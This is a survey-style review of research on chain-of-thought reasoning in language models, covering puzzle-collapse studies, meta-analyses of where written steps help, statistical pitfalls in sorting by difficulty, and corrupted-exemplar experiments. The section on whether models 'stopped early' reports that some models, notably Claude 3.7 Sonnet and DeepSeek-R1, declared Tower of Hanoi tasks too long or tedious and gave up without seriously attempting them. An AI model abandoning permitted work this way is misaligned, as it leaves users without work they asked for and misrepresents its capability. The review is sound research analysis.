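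3. On large puzzles, both kinds of model scored about zero.

Long reasoning therefore delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A delay alone can produce all three regimes, because two falling curves that start and end together differ only in the middle.

The reasoning models' advantage on medium puzzles did not come simply from using more tokens. Shojaee and colleagues let the standard models try repeatedly until they had used as many tokens as the reasoning models, and counted a success if any attempt was right. The reasoning models still did better.

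### Tower of Hanoi, disk by disk

A solver moves n disks by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table lists what Shojaee and colleagues reported about reasoning models at several puzzle sizes.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
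| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all |
| 7 | 127 | Scores had begun to collapse |
| 8 | 255 | R1 solved 18.2 per cent; the first wrong move typically came around move 40 to 50 |
| 9 | 511 | R1 collapsed |
| 10 | 1,023 | The first wrong move typically came around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | Claude's first wrong move came before move 50 |

With up to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early in its chain of thought and then went on to try wrong ones. With five to seven, later attempts were more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none was correct. The number of reasoning tokens rose with the size of the puzzle, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models mostly had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left.

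A steep fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning. A model that made each move correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would solve 86 per cent of five-disk puzzles, 28 per cent of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1 per cent of ten-disk puzzles. But if the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move however many disks there were. Claude's first mistakes came earlier with 12 disks than with 10, so its error rate seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle.

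### Did the models run out of room or stop early?

The first objection concerned the length of the answers. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, calculated that a list of moves takes about 10 tokens per move. A limit of 64,000 tokens then allows 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the sizes where the models began to fail. Lawsen therefore argued that the models stopped early by choice, and cited outputs in which a model described the pattern and then broke off to keep the answer short. Goedecke, in a blog post, made a similar argument about the falling token counts. DeepSeek-R1's output called the task tedious even with few disks, and Goedecke thought models avoided writing out hundreds of moves.

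Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but pointed out that the first wrong move usually came long before the end of the list. They also reran R1 at temperature zero, which removes randomness from the choice of tokens, to check whether unlucky choices in a long answer had caused the collapse. R1 still collapsed, and on Tower of Hanoi it did so one disk earlier, at eight.

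Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Accuracy still fell sharply at around eight disks, so a limit on the length of one answer cannot be the whole cause. When two copies of the model took turns, performance was worse from four disks on. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. With 10 trials per size, the exact point of failure is uncertain.

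Whether a model stops early depends heavily on the model. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) ran six reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. A panel of language models checked each chain of thought for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. Such statements appeared in 73 per cent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models that Apple had studied most closely. The share was 42 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, 20 per cent for o4-mini, 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

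For the older Claude and for R1, then, a score of zero on a large puzzle often meant that the model had not seriously tried, though it might still have failed if it had. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model further on correct solutions that contained no such statements. This cut their rate by more than half and improved accuracy more than training on all correct solutions did. The solutions were for the same puzzle, though, so the training may also have taught the model to solve it.

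### Crossings that nobody could make

Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. Apple had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, but under the rules a boat that size can get at most five pairs across.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted this and kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main result still stood because most models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Claude could make 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggested that this was because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, an explanation that recalls GPT-4's success with rot-13 and failure with rot-2.

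When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, it solved them with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes about 200 moves at that size. It also easily solved puzzles with a two-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, although the experiment was meant to use it as one.

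### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, each in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to give firm figures. Listing the solution directly would have meant writing out 32,767 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to test reasoning, and that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compared letting a model use code to letting a student use software in an integration exam. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, treats the Apple result as a serious setback for language models, but concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. It responds that people invented computers to do such tedious work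 reliably.

The two sides were measuring different abilities. A correct program shows that a model knows the method, or at least remembers it, while a correct list of moves shows that it can apply the method hundreds of times without a mistake. A user who can run the program needs only the first ability from the model.

### Supplying the method

Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that they lacked more than the method. The same happened in Checker Jumping, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at carrying out logical steps. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence for this, because the algorithm in that prompt was a trial-and-error search that left the model to explore many sequences of moves, whereas the Hanoi algorithm determines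 every move.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, repeated the Hanoi test with a simpler rule. They asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and told the model how to find each one. At move 12, for instance, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds that the last 1 is in the third place from the right, and moves the third-smallest disk. They also shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

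They explain the collapse by small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects relevant earlier tokens. As the text grows, the errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the errors can push the output. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

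With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 moves, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400. Accuracy stays near the maximum for a while and then falls quickly, without a sudden loss of any skill.

Raju and Netrapalli fitted the formula to eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it matched most of the results well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once a prompt made the model follow one fixed method. A curve with two free parameters can fit many smooth declines, so the fit alone does not prove the mechanism. Their account also explains a result that puzzled Stechly and colleagues, who saw models fail at long arithmetic despite getting every single-digit sum right. Errors that depend on text length would not show up in short sums.

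This account also suggests a way to write better prompts. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit was labeled with its place. Flash with this prompt beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The labels made it easier for the model to pick out the right digit at each step, without giving it any new knowledge of multiplication.

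### How far the point of collapse has moved

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Most puzzles had five levels of increasing difficulty, and some had more. The average score fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4.

On Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved levels 1 and 2. At level 4, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's original study, failed. Some newer models could therefore solve harder versions of this puzzle. But GPT-5 Pro also failed at level 4, although it had the best overall record, with about 80 per cent of its answers correct.

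Progress on the other puzzles was just as uneven. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) up to level 6, while most models failed from level 3. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were much more reliable than the others at River Crossing. No model solved the hardest puzzles about measuring water with two jugs, and only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved even level 1 of Sudoku. Improvement on one puzzle was a poor guide to improvement on another, so the point of collapse depends on both the model and the puzzle.

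These replications tested only models from 2025, so their results do not show how many disks the strongest models of late 2026 can move without code.

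## Gains compared across many tasks and difficulty levels

Sprague and colleagues compared a very wide range of tasks, using published results and their own experiments, and found that writing out steps helped mainly with mathematics and other work on symbols.

### Large gains on symbols, small ones elsewhere

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a CoT prompt with direct answering, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score rose from 45.5 to 56.9 per cent across these three categories, but from 56.1 to 56.8 across all the others.

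A ceiling effect cannot explain the difference, because both groups started near the middle of the scale. The first group's log-odds rose by 0.46 and the second's by 0.03. An average near the middle could still come from a mixture of very easy and very hard questions. Many tests of knowledge probably have this mixture, since writing more steps cannot help a model recall a fact it never learned.

Published results may overstate the gains, because researchers tend to test CoT where they expect it to help. Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. A step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It made little or no difference to accuracy on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. Gains were moderate on murder mysteries, which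 combine formal rules with everyday judgement. Adding solved examples did little to change which tasks benefited.

Some of the exceptions involved calculation in datasets not classed as mathematical. On 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, Sprague and colleagues tested 182 pairs of model and dataset and found 59 statistically significant gains. Of these, 26 were on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and its harder successor MMLU Pro. Ten models also gained on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, which includes the murder mysteries. Both were designed to need several steps of reasoning. Sprague and colleagues then split the MMLU and MMLU Pro questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. As much as 95 per cent of the total gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign, and on the rest direct answers were almost as accurate as step-by-step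 ones. The split is rough, because a question that needed arithmetic but contained no equals sign would have counted as non-mathematical if the model failed to notice that it had to calculate.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues also tried to find out which part of a solution the written steps improve, the plan or its execution. For example, if 48 is 20 per cent higher than the true number of people at an event, the plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short program or a set of logical statements, then either answer at once, work through the plan step by step, or hand it to an external solver such as a Python interpreter.

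Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing, especially on mathematics, where models did much better than when they wrote a plan and answered immediately. In most settings, they did better still with the external solver. Sprague and colleagues call CoT "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers", though the comparison covers only problems that a solver can accept. These findings agree with the Tower of Hanoi results, where models could write a correct program for a puzzle whose moves they could not list without error.

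### Two studies that disagree about difficulty

Mathematics might benefit more from written steps simply because it is harder. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question ten times without CoT, then sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by average success rate across the models. Written steps raised accuracy greatly at the two hardest levels, but made little difference or did some harm at the two easiest. Most mathematics questions were at the hard levels and most common-sense questions at the easy ones, so Li and colleagues concluded that difficulty explains much of the advantage in mathematics.

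Malik (2024) found nearly the opposite in an undergraduate thesis, *Lost in the Logic*. Malik tested GPT-3.5 on 43 five-choice questions about logic games, which were part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, until 2024. A typical game asks how to divide six cookbooks between two publishing seasons under several conditions. The most successful prompts with solved examples raised the model's score on the easiest level from 23.6 to as much as 36.3 per cent, but some of them lowered it on the hardest.

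| | Li and colleagues | Malik |
|---|---|---|
| What set the difficulty level | Models' average success without written steps | Ratings from an LSAT preparation site |
| Prompt before the help | A question with no CoT prompt | "Let's think step by step" |
| Help added | A CoT prompt | One to five solved examples with steps |
| Largest gain | Hardest questions | Easiest questions |
| Little gain, or a loss | Easiest questions | Hardest questions, with some prompts |

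The two studies disagree much less once difficulty means difficulty for the model. In Li and colleagues' study, a "hard" question is one that models get wrong when they don't write out any steps, which includes many school word problems whose individual steps are simple. The "easy" questions in Malik's study are easy for people, but GPT-3.5 scored 23.6 per cent on them, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so they would have been near the hard end of Li and colleagues' scale.

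In both cases the help worked on questions where the model scored poorly but could probably carry out the individual steps. On the hardest logic games, GPT-3.5 may not have been able to keep track of the conditions at all. Malik suggests another reason, that a detailed example can push a model into a line of reasoning that doesn't suit the new question.

Malik's figures are weak evidence on their own. The 43 questions were spread over five levels, so each level averaged about nine. Malik also tried five to nine prompts for each number of examples and plotted the best one. The standard deviation of overall scores between trials was about 4 points. If all that variation were luck, the best of five to nine trials would beat the average by about 5 or 6 points.

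A comparison on all 413 questions in Malik's collection avoids this selection. Asking for steps raised GPT-3.5's score from 21.3 to 23.2 per cent and GPT-4's from 30.0 to 33.0. On the 65 or so easiest questions, the gains were 4.9 and 4.0 points. The gains were again larger on easier questions, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

GPT-4's results on the smaller set are harder to fit with the idea that help works best where a model half succeeds. It solved 47 per cent of the 43 questions when Malik asked only for step-by-step reasoning, but 38 per cent with the best of Malik's four prompts that included solved examples.

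### How sorting by a baseline score can create a gain

Part of Li and colleagues' result follows from their method. A question that models solve more than 80 per cent of the time can gain at most 20 points, while one they solve less than 10 per cent of the time can gain more than 90 and lose fewer than 10. On questions with two options, a prompt that made a model guess at random would seem to help greatly at the hardest level and do harm at the easiest.

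Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average on a second measurement, adds to the problem. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 questions and answers each one once. It gets about 500 wrong. If a researcher labels those 500 "hard" and tries a new prompt that has no effect, the model will solve about half of them, an apparent gain of 50 percentage points. The 500 "easy" questions will show an apparent loss of about the same size.

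Asking each question many times reduces regression to the mean. A question that a model solves 20 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of producing no correct answer in ten tries. Li and colleagues pooled 40 answers for each question. If all four models had a 20 per cent success rate, the pooled average would have only a 3 per cent chance of falling below 10 per cent. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains little of their result.

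But with pooling, a question could fall into the hardest level even if one of the four models solved it almost 40 per cent of the time and the others never did. A researcher can avoid both problems by sorting questions separately for each model, using one batch of answers to sort them and a fresh batch to measure the baseline.

The effect is much larger in a small experiment in *BengaliFig* (Al Sefat, 2025). Al Sefat gave eight models 435 Bengali riddles with four options each, then picked the 30 that exactly one model had solved. On these 30, a prompt with two worked examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0 to 30 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 20 to 43.3 per cent, while GPT-5's stayed at 43.3 per cent. Al Sefat concluded that written reasoning helps models that start low and has diminishing returns for stronger ones.

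The way the riddles were selected could produce most of that pattern even if the prompt had no effect. One model in eight had solved each riddle, so the average starting score had to be 12.5 per cent, half the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With the new prompt the average was 30 per cent. GPT-4.1 started at zero only because the selection included no riddles it had solved, and it scored 69 per cent on the full set. GPT-5 had the highest starting score on the 30 riddles, so it had the most lucky answers to lose. Al Sefat warns that 30 riddles is a small sample.

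### The questions that solved examples bring within reach

In *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, Cui and Sachan (2025) divided questions into three zones for each model: those it solved directly, those it solved only with solved examples, and those it solved in neither case. They tested eight Llama models on GSM8K and on EZStance, where a model decides whether a text is for, against or neutral on a topic. The term "zone of proximal development" comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who used it for problems that a learner can solve with support but not alone.

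Models differed in which questions they needed examples to solve. On GSM8K, the sets of questions that two models solved directly had an average overlap of 84 per cent, measured as a share of the smaller set. The overlap was 58 per cent for questions that needed examples and 42 per cent for unsolved questions. A fixed list of "medium" questions would therefore miss many of those where examples help a particular model.

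Cui and Sachan also estimated how the help varied with difficulty. In simplified form, their model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s + g × h

where s is the model's log-odds of solving the question alone, h is the help from the examples, and g is 1 with examples and 0 without. If examples helped equally everywhere, h would be the same for every question. On GSM8K, h tended to be larger where s was larger, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.53. Examples therefore helped somewhat more on questions that a model was closer to solving, even in log-odds. On EZStance the correlation was negative, so the most help went to questions that the models found hardest. Cui and Sachan suggest that a model can sometimes lack the knowledge for a task but pick it up easily from examples, as when a test uses unusual labels.

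These estimates depend on the fitted formula, because when a model answers correctly both with and without examples, it is hard to tell how much the examples helped. The middle zone is also hard to measure. Cui and Sachan chose examples that maximised the probability of the known right answer, which an ordinary user could not do. This may have steered a model towards the answer as well as teaching it the task, especially with only three possible labels. They think they underestimated the size of the middle zone, since better examples might exist. When they instead chose examples by similarity to the question, accuracy was about 20 points lower. Some of those examples turned right answers into wrong ones, a loss of up to 14 points on GSM8K and 18 on EZStance, and for Llama 3 70B the losses exceeded the gains.

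Comparing models on one test can also show whether low-scoring models benefit from help. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models without built-in reasoning 769 university questions on quantum science, three quarters of them algebraic. Asking for steps helped some of the strongest models most, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Max. Many models with low starting scores gained little, even though they had the most room to improve. The weaker models probably lacked the physics or algebra that the steps required.

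### Switching reasoning on and off

Newer models with an optional reasoning mode allow a similar comparison. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and then further trained with reinforcement learning. They suppressed its reasoning by adding a sentence stating that it had finished thinking. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) gives scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B in its thinking and no-thinking modes. In the table below, AIME, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond and MMLU-STEM are multiple-choice science tests.

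| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning suppressed (%) | Reasoning on (%) | Gain (points) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained 7B | AIME 2024 | 27.7 | 56.0 | 28.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-trained 7B | OlympiadBench | 39.3 | 59.3 | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| R1-trained 7B | AMC 2023 | 60.2 | 83.4 | 23.2 | 1.2 |
| R1-trained 7B | MATH500 | 82.8 | 94.6 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| R1-trained 7B | GSM8K | 86.7 | 91.6 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
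| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 20.7 | 61.7 | 41.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA Diamond | 42.8 | 53.1 | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 82.2 | 92.0 | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-STEM | 84.5 | 90.3 | 5.8 | 0.5 |

The 7B model gained more than twice as much on AIME as on MATH500 in percentage points, but about the same in log-odds, so the smaller percentage-point gain on MATH500 looks like a ceiling effect. On GSM8K, however, reasoning helped less even in log-odds. A middling starting score also does not guarantee a large gain. Qwen3-4B started at 43 per cent on GPQA Diamond and gained 10 points, but started at 21 per cent on AIME and gained 41. Many GPQA questions depend on specialist knowledge, which longer reasoning may not supply.

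The "suppressed" scores overstate how well the model answers directly. Zhang and colleagues found that it kept reasoning anyway on 42.6 per cent of AIME attempts and 9.4 per cent of MATH500 attempts. Similarly, in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored 24 per cent on AIME with thinking off and 63 per cent with it on, but it still wrote about 4,000 tokens on average with thinking off. A comparison with answers that had no written steps would probably show larger gains, especially on the hard problems.

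Zhang and colleagues also gave their model 256 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model solved 86 per cent of problems with reasoning and 85 per cent with the prompt that suppressed it. The 85 per cent fell to 75 when they excluded attempts in which the model reasoned anyway. So the model could solve most of these problems at least occasionally without long reasoning, but reasoning made it much more reliable. Lucky guesses inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time.

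### Reasoning effort in the models of 2026

With many of the strongest models, researchers can now only compare lower and higher reasoning effort. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on logic problems about which items are in front of or behind others. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Medium and high effort both gave nearly perfect scores on problems up to size 1,024, which were too easy to show what high effort added. At size 2,048, accuracy was 64.5 per cent at low effort, 85.0 at medium and 94.0 at high. But even at high effort, accuracy fell to 65 per cent when the same large problems appeared in an equivalent form.

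On other tests, models have room to improve, but more effort does not clearly help. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) compared low and high effort for five recent models on industrial fault diagnosis. At low effort they scored between 35 and 58 per cent, roughly the range where models should have most to gain. At high effort, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to a gain of 5.6 for Claude Opus 5.5, and every margin of error included zero. With about 72 cases per model, gains of 10 points or more remain possible for some of them.

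A low score may also come from lacking a skill that reasoning can't replace. On 85 questions about images in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 rose from 2.4 per cent (two correct answers) with no reasoning to 10.6 per cent (nine) at its highest effort, at nearly a hundred times the cost. The gain is large in log-odds, about 1.6, but too few questions changed to estimate it well. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost per question. According to the paper, the models fail to extract the right details from the image, so extra steps start from bad information.

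More effort can lower a score. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini answered the same 200 questions at low and high effort. Sol's score rose from 59.5 to 74.0 per cent, while Gemini's fell from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent, or from 31 correct answers to 16. Sol's results also varied by topic. Its score rose from 40 to 100 per cent on driven pendulums but fell from 70 to 50 per cent on stress patterns in transparent material, though each figure comes from only ten questions.

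An average gain can hide losses of this kind. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a model called Inkling solved a net 16 more questions at medium effort than at low effort, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, all eight models tested failed some tasks at their highest effort setting that they had solved at their lowest. Some such losses would occur by chance. If one success in four attempts counts as solving a question, a model that succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts has a 59 per cent chance of solving it in one round and a 41 per cent chance of failing all four attempts in the next.

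### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether CoT causes such losses on six kinds of task where psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words. Models also did worse with CoT on three of the six.

In the clearest case, Liu and colleagues built 4,400 problems from 100 artificial grammars, each a set of rules for generating strings of letters. A model saw 15 strings that followed one grammar and had to say whether a new string did too. The wrong strings differed from valid ones by a single letter, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

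| Model | Direct answering (%) | With CoT (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |

The limits of the scale affect losses as well as gains. Writing out steps lowered GPT-4o's score by 23 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 2, but both models lost more than half of their lead over guessing. Llama lost fewer points because it started only slightly above guessing.

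Liu and colleagues also report that o1-preview scored 57.7 per cent on a subset where GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning on either one. GPT-4o's own fall is better evidence of that effect. The most likely explanation is that the model could recognise valid strings from their overall pattern, but did worse when it tried to put the rules into words.

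The same mismatch seems to explain the other two cases. When models had to recognise a face among similar ones, CoT lowered the scores of all six models that Liu and colleagues tested, perhaps because words describe faces poorly. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions, they took up to 331 per cent more rounds to get every label right with CoT, probably because written reasoning kept leading them back to the simple rule.

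CoT did not consistently hurt performance on the remaining three tasks. Models generally improved at spotting logical contradictions and at weighing many features in a choice. Liu and colleagues think this is because models know formal logic and can keep a long list of features in the prompt, whereas people in the original experiments had little training in logic and limited memory. CoT made little difference on a task about tilting glasses of water, where people do better by imagining the movement.

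Studies from 2026 found similar losses in tests of everyday reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions, where models sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned their way out of it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people know or believe. The correlation alone is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes failures, since models may reason for longer on harder questions. The stronger evidence is that limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, and that models did best with a moderate amount of reasoning.

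## Altering the examples or the written reasoning

Comparisons across tasks show where step-by-step prompts help, but questions that differ in difficulty usually also differ in subject, length and format. An intervention keeps the question and the model fixed and changes one part of the prompt or of the written reasoning. If the score hardly changes, that part was probably not producing the gain. Researchers have given models solved examples with wrong answers or false steps, corrupted a model's own reasoning partway through, and replaced the reasoning with meaningless text.

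### Exemplars with random answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether one sentence paraphrases another. The prompts contained 16 exemplars without reasoning steps. Replacing each exemplar's answer with one picked at random from the possible answers lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most cases the models still did much better than with no exemplars.

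Other changes reduced scores more. Replacing the exemplars' questions with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the answer directly. The models apparently took the type of text and the set of allowed answers from the exemplars, and could already match one to the other. Correct pairing still mattered in some cases, since GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every exemplar had a wrong answer.

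### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two ways in which exemplars can help. In task recognition, the exemplars tell a model which of the tasks it can already do is meant. In task learning, the model picks up a rule from the exemplars that it did not have before. Recognition alone does not depend on which answer goes with which question, so for a new question x and k exemplars

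P(y | x, pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = P(y | x, questions x₁, …, xₖ, answers y₁, …, yₖ)

Pan and colleagues tested recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets. When the examples had random answers, the model could only recognize the task. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the answers with arbitrary numbers, so that 0 might mean "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next.

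When the exemplars had random answers, scores stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of exemplars. Even a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points with eight exemplars. Scores with arbitrary numbers as answers rose with both model size and the number of exemplars, and the largest GPT-3 matched its score with ordinary answers after only 16 exemplars. Pan and colleagues caution that a model might still be linking the numbers to concepts it already knew, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

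An example that only identifies the task doesn't show how to do it, so it can help only a model that already has the skill. In the f × e account of cipher scores, such an example raises only f, the chance of finding the rule.

Task learning can give a model a rule it lacked. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested this with altered rules of arithmetic, under which the ordinary answer is right only about 20 per cent of the time. It gave models up to 512 exemplars. Scores generally rose with more exemplars, but not for the smallest models. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 17.4 per cent with no exemplars and 19.4 per cent with either 8 or 64. Llama 3 8B improved to 32.7 per cent, then dropped sharply after 128 exemplars. Very long prompts can therefore teach some models something new, although *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) notes that most earlier research on such prompts used classification tasks, which need little reasoning.

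### Exemplars with false steps

Two studies applied the same approach to exemplars with written reasoning. *Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) put wrong equations such as "5 + 3 = 7" into the exemplars for PaLM-62B, a smaller version of PaLM. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) used steps that started from the facts in the question but did not lead to the answer. In one problem, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35 of them. The false solution begins by calculating how many more chocolates one sister has than the other.

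The table shows GSM8K scores in per cent. A dash means the study did not report that variant in its main results.

| Exemplars in the prompt | PaLM-62B (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh) | text-davinci-002 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 10.1 | 15.4 |
| Correct steps | 27.4 | 48.5 |
| False steps | 24.4 | 39.5 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 | – |
| Equations without words | 10.0 | – |
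| Steps in scrambled order | – | 23.1 |
| Steps unrelated to the question | – | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues say that false steps kept over 80 per cent of the performance of correct ones, but this figure compares total scores. As a share of the gain over exemplars without steps, it is 73 per cent, and for Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's model it is 83 per cent. When text-davinci-002 reached the right answer, the steps it wrote were almost always sound, even though its exemplars were not. False exemplars lowered performance about as much on short problems as on long ones. The model could therefore already do much of the arithmetic, and the exemplars mainly prompted it to write relevant steps in a sensible order.

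Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also found a task where false steps greatly reduced accuracy. The model had to judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" was plausible. Correct exemplars, which named the athlete's sport and then the sport of the activity, raised accuracy from 71.1 to 93.7 per cent. Exemplars that named the wrong sport lowered it to 46.0 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The answer depends on whether the two sports match, so naming the wrong sport probably taught the model a false rule.

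On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that illogical exemplars scored almost as well as valid ones on average. Prabhakar and colleagues' flawed cipher exemplars also did almost no harm. But both studies in the table chose tasks where written steps were known to help greatly. They show what produces a large gain but cannot explain why written steps give no gain on other tasks.

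### What exemplars add for newer models

If exemplars mainly tell a model what to do, they should add little once an instruction does the same. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested this in 2025 with open models, all instructed to reason step by step. At first, exemplars seemed to help on GSM8K. However, the usual scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, while the instruction told models to put the answer in a marked box. Once the program read the box instead, the prompt without exemplars scored highest. The exemplars had mostly taught the models to put the answer last, which is where the original program read it.

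In the corrected scores, exemplars still clearly helped Llama 3.2 1B and two older 7-billion-parameter models, perhaps because these models struggled to produce the steps themselves, but stronger models gained nothing or a fraction of a point. Replacing half of the exemplars' text with "XXX" usually made little difference to Qwen2.5 models, so they seem to have largely ignored the exemplars. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 worked better as exemplars than the traditional ones but rarely beat a prompt with no exemplars.

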